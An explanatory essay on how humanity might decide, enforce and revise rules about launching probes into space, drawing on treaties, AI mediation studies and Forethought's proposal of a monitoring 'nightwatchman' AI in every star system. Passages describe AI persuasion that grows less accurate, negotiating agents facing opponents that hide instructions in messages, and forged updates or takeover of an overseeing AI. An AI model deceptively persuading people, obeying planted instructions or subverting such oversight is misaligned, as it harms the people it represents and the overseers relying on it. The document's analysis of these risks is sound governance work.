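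*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes the ability to make believable commitments as "dual-use". It makes trade safer when an AI can prove it will erase a secret, but it also makes extortion more effective when an AI can prove it will carry out a threat. Nobody may be able to call off such a threat once it is set up. The unbreakable contracts that would support moral trade also make threats more dangerous.

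On many moral views, terrible things count for more than good things of the same size. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that even a small fraction of resources spent on carrying out threats could then destroy most of the future's value. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to those who are more willing. Paying people not to be cruel carries a similar risk. If the minority in the earlier example pays owners to treat digital minds well, some owners may create miserable ones to collect payment.

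MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that everyone would agree to an effective ban on threats, or that it would last. Parties who expect to gain from threats would demand something in return for giving them up, which would also be extortion. The ban therefore has to be in place before the bargaining it protects, and bind people who never accepted it.

### What experiments have found

AI mediators have had some success helping people find common ground. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) tested one, named the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, on more than 5,000 people in Britain. Members of a small group each wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several statements for the group, another model predicted how each member would rank them, and a simulated vote picked one. After the members criticized that statement, the system revised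 it. Participants preferred the AI's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

That is a small advantage over human mediators, who can't write thousands of statements at once. But the participants didn't have to live with the result, so they had little reason to misstate their opinions. Endorsing a fair statement about a policy is easier than accepting a launch date that may lead to your death.

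A chatbot can also help people prepare for a discussion. Revel (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, assigned 1,173 Americans to 391 groups. Some talked beforehand to a chatbot that helped them examine their own views without steering them. Their groups had better discussions, with more careful arguments and more respect for objections. The average group that used the chatbot scored higher than about 62% of groups that did not prepare. The effect was largest where people disagreed. The study mainly measured the quality of discussion, though, and people can discuss a question well and still disagree.

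AI delegates have so far bargained mostly over small stakes. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) had AI agents haggle as buyer and seller over a single item, and varied how much each agent was told. In some of the simulated sales, one agent received extra information without the other knowing. Parties with better access to data could have the same advantage in negotiations over space.

MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* reports that warmer agents got better results in an international contest between AI negotiators. That is good news for cooperation, but an agent's warmth has nothing to do with the merits of its party's case.

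*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents that bargain for invented people, sometimes against opponents who lie or hide instructions in their messages. It finds that reaching an agreement doesn't show that an agent represented its person faithfully. This matters more for a shared choice than for a purchase that can be returned, because a party can't take back its delegate's consent after the probes have left.

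An AI might change people's minds instead of bargaining with them. Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. When GPT-4 knew basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, it was more persuasive than a human in 64% of the comparisons that weren't ties. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Special training made models up to 51% more persuasive, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

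Both studies measured people's opinions after short conversations, usually with no AI arguing the other side. In a real campaign, opposing AIs might partly cancel each other out, but only if they were of similar quality. Even then, voters could end up with more false beliefs than they started with. So far, the evidence supports using AI to draft compromises and help people think. It gives much less support for letting a party's AI lobby the other voters in private.

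### Letting AI decide

The parties could also hand the decision to AI, as AI 2040 partly proposes. In the scenario *Introducing Plan A* describes, governments hand the "sovereignty layer" to AI around 2040, once they are very certain that their AIs are aligned. People keep control of ordinary policy, including a president's day-to-day decisions. But if someone attempted a coup and tried to launch nuclear missiles, the AI controlling the missiles would refuse.

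An AI with this limited job could stop a probe from leaving before the parties had decided, without choosing a future for them. But Plan A also gives AI a larger role. Countries or companies may give their AIs different values, and the AIs would settle conflicts through economic bargaining that people couldn't follow. Later, superintelligent AIs would solve whichever philosophical problems can be solved and help governments plan humanity's future in space.

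A few AIs bargaining for large groups would avoid the worst problems of having many vetoes. They would still need protection against threats and a default outcome if they failed to agree, and the people they represented couldn't check whether the bargain was fair.

The plan also depends on AI being good at philosophy. When a reader asked why the delegates in the scenario didn't ask superintelligent AI what an ideal civilization would look like before negotiating their treaty, one of the plan's authors granted that making AI good at philosophy may be very hard.

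The author replied that people should mostly hand such questions to AI by then, and that the scenario gave specific answers only to make the future more concrete. The author also wished the team had thought more carefully about how AI would become good at philosophy. The author's main hope was that many people would have years to work on that problem with AIs of roughly human ability before superintelligence arrived.

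Those years would help, but it is hard to tell when the work is finished, because nobody has an independent way to check an answer about what the universe is for. An AI trained to give answers that people find convincing might become better at convincing them without becoming better at philosophy.

Competent AIs might not agree with one another either. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that better reasoning would lead everyone to the same moral view. If there is no objective moral truth, people who start with different values and different ways of reflecting have little reason to reach the same conclusions. If there is one, it may seem so strange that people refuse to act on it. People may also choose AI advisers that share their outlook, as politicians do with human advisers.

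If the AIs disagreed, the parties would have to go back to bargaining or voting. Even if the AIs agreed, they might share the same mistake, so the parties would still have to ask why they agreed. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes AI agents that converged on one of two meaningless options without being rewarded for agreeing. Before giving AIs the final say, the parties could have rival developers train them separately and have each AI answer without seeing the others' work. Agreement between those AIs would be better evidence, but the parties would still have to decide together whether to accept it.

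## Enforcing and revising the decision

Suppose the parties agree that nobody may launch a probe for a century. Some of them will come to regret agreeing, and all of them will learn things that nobody knew when they made the rule. They therefore need a way to make one another comply and a way to change the rule. Countries have tried to do both in a few worldwide treaties:

| Treaty | Who decided, and how | How members secure compliance | How the rules change |
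|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | Twelve countries, unanimously | They may inspect one another's bases at any time | Every member with a vote must agree |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | UN members, by consensus, then each country by ratifying | Each state supervises its own companies and pays for damage they do | A majority must accept an amendment, which binds only those that accept it |
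| Moon Agreement, 1979 | The same | They may inspect one another's facilities on the Moon | The same |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Countries that made or used ozone-destroying chemicals, later every country | Reports, aid for poorer members and limits on trade with outsiders | Two-thirds can tighten an existing limit for everyone |

### Consensus in Antarctica, votes on ozone

By the 1950s seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica, and three of the claims overlapped. The Antarctic Treaty leaves those claims as they were but bars new ones while it is in force. This let the members agree on peaceful use and open inspection without first settling who owned what.

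Today 29 countries have a vote under the Antarctic Treaty, and any of them can block a measure. In 1988 the members finished negotiating a convention that would have allowed mining under strict conditions. Australia and France refused to ratify it, and in 1991 the members banned mining instead. In 2022 China blocked special protection for emperor penguins. Because the consensus rule leaves existing arrangements in place when any member objects, it protected the continent from mining but also prevented more protection for the penguins.

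The mining ban has no expiry date, although people often say it expires in 2048. From that year, any voting member can call a conference to review it. Lifting the ban would require ratification by three-quarters of the voting members, including all 26 that had a vote in 1991, and binding rules for mining would have to be in force first. If a change approved by the conference hasn't taken effect within three years, any member may leave the agreement.

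The Montreal Protocol is easier to change. In 1987 its members agreed to halve their production of CFCs, chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the 1990s. As the evidence of damage grew, they agreed in 1990 to end production by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996. To tighten the limit on a listed chemical, the members first try to reach consensus. If that fails, they can pass the change with two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the rest. The change binds even the members that voted against it. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

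In practice the members have always reached consensus on these adjustments. The possibility of a vote may have helped, since a country that expects to lose has a reason to compromise. But nobody knows how a powerful country would react to being outvoted.

Members report their own production, and those reports missed a large violation. In 2018 atmospheric scientists found that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for about five years. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, the Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions fell. Enforcement eventually worked, mainly because scientists could detect the gas in air samples taken far from the factories and because the gas did its damage slowly.

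### Who may take what in space

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty forbids "national appropriation" of outer space, including the Moon, by claims of sovereignty, by use or by any other means. But the treaty doesn't define appropriation, and countries have no forum for settling what it means (Sandler, *Governing Outer Space*, 2025). The United States, Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates let companies own the resources they extract in space, much as fishers own their catch without owning the sea. Russia and several developing countries regard this as appropriation.

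Lawyers also disagree about whether the ban covers the use of resources. Su (2022), in *Legal status of abiotic resources in outer space*, argues that it doesn't, because its purpose is to prevent conflicts over territory. ESIL's *Space Mining in Practice* describes the legality of space mining as highly controversial. Some countries accept the ban but still claim part of space. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on principles governing the activities of States*, Colombia attached a statement to its ratification that the stretch of geostationary orbit corresponding to its territory is part of Colombia.

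The distinction between land and resources means little for self-replicating probes, which could turn an entire asteroid into copies of themselves without anyone claiming territory. Even the American reading covers only extracted material, so dividing up whole galaxies, as Plan A proposes, would need a new agreement.

The Moon Agreement was an attempt to settle the question. It declares the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind and obliges its members to set up an international system for managing them once mining becomes feasible. Space Hubs Africa's *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* reports that a UN subcommittee worked on it from 1972 to 1979, and that it did not get the five ratifications it needed to enter into force until 1984. Fewer than 20 countries belong to it today, and none is a major space power. Saudi Arabia announced in 2023 that it would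 leave. The UN General Assembly had adopted the text without a vote, but this consensus among diplomats was a poor guide to whether their governments would ratify it.

The United States then took another approach, signing the Artemis Accords with seven partners in 2020. The accords are non-binding principles for exploring the Moon and beyond. Signatories affirm that extracting resources isn't inherently national appropriation, and they plan "safety zones" around their operations. Sandler counted 59 signatories in December 2025, and Uzbekistan became the 77th on October 19, 2026 (NASA 2026). About 40% of the UN's members have now signed, but Russia and China have not. They object that safety zones amount to appropriation, and they are planning their own lunar research station. Some scholars think the accords could turn the American reading into customary law, meaning rules that countries follow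 because they believe the law requires it, but Sandler doubts that this has happened.

The UN is also trying again to agree on principles for using space resources. A working group published its first official draft, COPUOS's *Initial draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* (2025), in March of that year. By October its members still had no common understanding on a clause about extraction and national appropriation. The clause, as quoted in Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025), closely follows the wording of the Artemis Accords. In April 2026 the group's chair, Steven Freeland, said it was aiming for consensus by 2027, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*.

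The group published a tidier draft in September, at the first of six meetings planned before April 2027. Ünüvar (2026), in *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS*, thinks these principles may become the foundation of international law on space resources. But they will not be binding, and countries that disagree about extraction could accept a vague text and each keep interpreting it in their own way.

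### What treaties can't tell us

The treaties are encouraging in one respect. Countries that distrusted one another accepted inspections in Antarctica during the Cold War, and every country eventually joined the Montreal Protocol. Countries also agreed on rules for space before most of them could get there, which supports MacAskill's advice to agree on a delay before anyone has much to lose from it.

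But complying required little sacrifice. Nobody had a profitable mine in Antarctica, and manufacturers found substitutes for CFCs. The Outer Space Treaty has lasted for almost 60 years partly because nobody has been able to occupy much of space. Its members began to disagree about its meaning as mining became more plausible. A party that could win thousands of galaxies by cheating would be more tempted to cheat than any party to these treaties has been.

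A violator on Earth also still depends on others for trade, travel and loans, which they can cut off. A party that leaves in a fleet of probes needs nothing from the people it left behind.

The exit clauses wouldn't work for a launch ban either. Members can leave the two space treaties on a year's notice, and the Montreal Protocol on the same notice after a few years' membership. Such a clause would let a party build its probes, give notice and leave legally a year later. Any right to withdraw would have to require the party to dismantle its probes first.

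### Why punishment comes too late

Suppose a settler seizes an occupied galaxy whose nearest neighbor is a million light-years away. The neighbor finds out a million years later, and a fleet travelling at 99% of the speed of light takes slightly over a million more years to arrive. By then the settler has had two million years to prepare. The threat of punishment also deters very little. If the settler discounts the future by just one part in 100,000 a year, a penalty two million years away counts for about two billionths as much as an immediate one.

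It is also unclear who would send the fleet. Forethought observes that punishing an aggressor may be difficult and require a lot of resources, and that civilizations in nearby galaxies would rather stay out of the conflict and strengthen their own defenses. Each would benefit if another civilization went instead. After a catastrophe like vacuum decay, neither the offender nor anyone who could punish it would be left.

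Long-distance trade has the same problem. On Earth, a trader can stop delivering as soon as the other side cheats, which keeps most people honest. Someone trading with a cheat in Andromeda would keep delivering for two million years before finding out, and warning the cheat's other trading partners could take even longer.

### An AI in every star system

Forethought therefore wants to prevent violations instead of punishing them. The name of its proposal comes from Nozick's nightwatchman state, a government that protects people and property, enforces contracts and does nothing else. The AI would work as follows:

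1. Nobody leaves the solar system until the parties have agreed on the AI's design and rules. It may be worth waiting until technology has almost stopped advancing, because people will then know better what the AI has to guard against.
2. When a probe founds a colony, its nightwatchman keeps enough power to defeat anybody there. It monitors the growth of industry and every new superintelligent AI, and makes sure that each of these AIs either shares its goals or can't interfere with it.
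3. It audits how colonists use computers and other resources, so that it can stop a forbidden project before anyone completes it. In everything else, the colonists govern themselves.
4. It lets a new probe leave only if the probe carries another copy of the nightwatchman and obeys the limits on racing.
5. If two parties in different star systems want a binding contract, their nightwatchmen can check that both keep it. The AI might also collect taxes for research or defense against aliens.

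The Outer Space Treaty already requires governments to give private spacecraft "continuing supervision". No government could supervise a spacecraft from light-years away, so a nightwatchman is one way to meet that duty.

The proposal still depends on ordinary enforcement at the start. If one party launches before the system is ready, neither its probe nor the probe's descendants will carry a nightwatchman, so inspectors in the solar system would have to stop every such launch. After that, the nightwatchmen would have to be almost perfectly reliable. With one for each of the 10²¹ stars within reach, a failure rate of one in a trillion would leave a billion star systems unguarded. Forethought admits that nobody can build anything reliable enough today, but hopes that backups, error correction and mathematically verified software will make it possible.

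### Changing the rules from far away

Nightwatchmen would accept updates from a legitimate authority. If someone discovered a new way to destroy the universe, the authority would tell every nightwatchman to watch for it. If people voted for a new prohibition, all the nightwatchmen would start enforcing it.

Distance slows both kinds of update. Suppose everyone in the Milky Way votes and officials near its center count the ballots. The most distant votes take about 50,000 years to arrive, and the result takes as long to travel back. By then the voters may have changed their minds or died. A warning about a dangerous experiment travels no faster, so colonists on the far side of the galaxy might discover the experiment before the warning reaches them.

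Each nightwatchman also has to verify that updates are genuine. Anyone who could forge one, or take over the office that issues them, would control every settled star system.

### Forethought's own objections

Forethought's first worry is lock-in. Rules that cover too much and are too hard to change could prevent moral and social progress, but if they cover too little or are too easy to change, somebody will find a way around them or rewrite them. Forethought is glad that no past government could fix its laws forever, and wants people to settle on a final version, if there ever is one, only after careful reflection. It argues that the proposal may involve the least lock-in that would avoid catastrophe, since the alternatives include filling space with a single kind of life or letting one wise AI make all the important decisions.

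A shared flaw is another danger. If every nightwatchman is identical, a single bug could affect every colony at once. The parties could commission several designs, but then it is more likely that at least one of them has a serious flaw. Suppose each design has an independent 1% chance of a hidden flaw and guards an equal fraction of the star systems:

| Designs | Chance that at least one has a flaw | Systems that one flawed design leaves exposed |
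|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | All |
| 10 | 10% | 10% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |

Using many nightwatchman designs is better if a design flaw would make a nightwatchman oppress its own colony, because one mistake can't then ruin every colony. But if a flaw would let a colonist start vacuum decay, a single design is better, because one unguarded system is enough to destroy the rest.

The parties might avoid this choice by putting the same three designs in every system and letting any two overrule the third. Either kind of failure would then require flaws in two of the three designs. The chance of that is about 0.03% if the designers make independent mistakes, but AIs that learn from the same data may well make the same ones.

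Surveillance would also have to be extensive, because the AI must notice attempts to build superweapons, launch probes or disable it. Forethought thinks the AI might have to watch every large industrial facility, and accepts that for some people this would make the future less valuable. The AI could enforce some rules less strictly than others, since violations such as tax evasion wouldn't be catastrophic. It could also switch itself off once the expansion of space has permanently separated the galaxies, though nothing would then prevent extreme suffering.

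Forethought would not trust any present government with this power, because a system built to find terrorists can also find dissidents. It supports the proposal only if designers can give strong guarantees that the AI will enforce nothing beyond the narrow list of universal rules. Without those guarantees, it would probably oppose the proposal.

That is the right condition, but some of the rules will be much harder to guarantee than others. Designers can specify fairly exactly that no probe may leave without a copy of the nightwatchman. "Astronomical suffering" is much vaguer, and a proof that software follows its instructions doesn't show that the instructions are right. The nightwatchman might interfere in ordinary life if the definition of suffering is too broad, or ignore minds the rule was meant to protect if it is too narrow. The parties could give the AI only the precise rules at first,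 but their probes would then leave with no guard against one of the worst dangers.

### Too easy or too hard to change

Any rule meant to last for centuries presents the dilemma behind Forethought's worry about lock-in. Suppose the parties review a rule every ten years and can choose between an easy and a hard procedure for changing it. The first two rows of this table are assumptions, and the other two follow from them:

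| | Easy procedure | Hard procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a harmful change passes at each review | 1% | 0.01% |
| Chance that a needed correction passes at each review | 90% | 1% |
| Chance of at least one harmful change in 1,000 years | 63% | 1% |
| Average wait to correct a mistake | 11 years | 1,000 years |

Neither procedure for revising the decision is attractive. The easy one is better if mistakes are likely and harmful changes can be undone. The hard one is better if a single harmful change could be permanent, for example by allowing the probes to launch.

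The parties don't have to use the same procedure for every change. Members of the Montreal Protocol can speed up cuts by a vote but need ratification to add a chemical. A launch agreement could similarly have three levels. A small scientific council could add a newly discovered danger to the forbidden list at once, but the addition would lapse unless the parties confirmed it. Removing a danger from the list would take a large majority. Changing who makes these decisions would be hardest. Even the council's power to make temporary additions would need limits, or it could be used to shut down a competitor's industry by calling it dangerous.

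Sandler proposes a regular conference of the Outer Space Treaty's members as a middle way. The conference couldn't amend the treaty, but it could agree on what the text means. For example, the treaty requires countries to act with "due regard" for one another's interests. In 2019 the UN's space committee adopted voluntary guidelines on matters such as debris, and a conference could declare that due regard includes following them. No legislature would have to ratify such a declaration. Sandler cites the UN climate treaty, whose members have added a great deal of detail to it in this way since 1992.

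This would probably work for debris, because nobody wants it. Sandler attributes the climate conferences' disappointing results to the cost of cutting emissions, not to the way the conferences make rules. A ban on launches would likewise be expensive for the party nearly ready to leave, and better procedures wouldn't change that. Reinterpretation can also be too easy. If diplomats can change what a rule means without asking the legislatures that ratified it, people may end up living under a rule they never accepted.

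### How a group can vote itself a dictator

A harmful change is most dangerous when it affects the procedure for making later changes. *The Politics of Collective Principals* (Anesi and Buisseret, 2022) proves that, under certain conditions, a group free to amend its own procedure will eventually give one member all the authority, with probability one.

In one model, a group repeatedly makes a joint offer to an outsider, such as a council offering to pay another party to leave its probes at home. The council doesn't know the lowest payment the outsider would accept. A generous offer always succeeds, while a lower one is cheaper but may fail. The council learns about the outsider's minimum from its response to a lower offer. How much each member values a deal varies from year to year. Before each year's offer, the members can use their current decision procedure to adopt a new procedure.

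Members who don't control future offers have an extra reason to gamble on a low offer. Once everybody knows what the outsider would accept, the members have less to disagree about, so each is less likely to dislike what the others decide next year. A member with permanent control doesn't need this protection, so it is more willing to make the generous offer.

Suppose five members decide by majority. Members 4 and 5 badly want a deal this year, and members 1 and 2 would rather gamble. Member 3 would also gamble under majority rule, but would make the generous offer if it had permanent control. So members 4 and 5 vote with member 3 to give it permanent control, and they get their deal.

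The members may hand over control in steps, perhaps first to members 4 and 5 jointly, but similar situations keep arising and eventually one member has sole control. Starting with unanimity doesn't prevent this, because if everyone except member 3 badly wants a deal, all five can be better off that year with member 3 in charge. In the model, a member that can veto every proposal and always makes the first one gets its way just as surely as an official dictator.

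The result depends on several assumptions:

- The members care mostly about the near future.
- Nobody but the outsider knows what it would accept, and this changes from time to time.
- The members' own interests also keep changing, and sometimes conflict.
- A deal is always worthwhile, so failing to agree is a waste.
- The members can amend their procedure before every offer.

A member that cares mostly about the near future can accept a deal that a more patient member would refuse. Suppose a deal gives member 4 a benefit of 10 units this year, but member 4 gives up its influence and so loses 1 unit in every later year. If it values each year at 80% of the year before, the later losses add up to 4 units and it accepts. If it values each year at 95% of the year before, they add up to 19 and it refuses.

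People who expect to live for centuries might be patient enough to refuse to trade their future influence for a deal today, but their delegates may serve for only a few years. Even a patient member might accept if the outsider is about to do something that could kill everyone. So the danger is greatest in an emergency, when the parties are also most likely to want a single leader.

The obvious safeguard is to make the procedure harder to amend. Requiring a second vote several years later should help, because by then members 4 and 5 would already have their deal and might no longer want to hand over control. A short delay before a change takes effect wouldn't help much, because member 3 could still vote for the generous offer this year in return for control next year. The parties could also forbid any member from holding both a veto and a permanent right to propose first.

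### Signs of failure

Enforcement may be failing if outsiders find violations before the inspectors do, as atmospheric scientists did with the banned CFC. Inspectors who report no violations may also be missing some. The parties can check by secretly staging some harmless violations and counting how many the inspectors catch.

Another sign is an inspection budget that shrinks while the activity it covers grows. The UN's space office has had a similar problem, although it doesn't inspect anything. *UNCOPUOS Legal Subcommittee 2025 Updates* (Jardine, 2025) reports that severe budget shortfalls forced the office to concentrate on core meetings and cut staff travel while more countries and companies were going into space.

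A nightwatchman could also do too much. The parties should publish what it stops and count how many cases involve the few dangers on its list. It has begun to govern if it increasingly stops protests, unpopular research or attempts to investigate it.

The amendment process may be failing if members stop trying to change the text and act on their own readings of it, as they have with Article II of the Outer Space Treaty. Rival groups may then write separate rules, so that one worldwide decision becomes several regional ones. Another sign of failure is a rule that goes unchanged for decades while the technology it covers becomes unrecognizable.

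The parties should be most suspicious of an amendment that reduces the number of members needed to pass the next one. Its supporters will probably have a good reason, such as an urgent deal that the old procedure would delay. In Anesi and Buisseret's example, every member that votes to put a single member in charge is better off that year.
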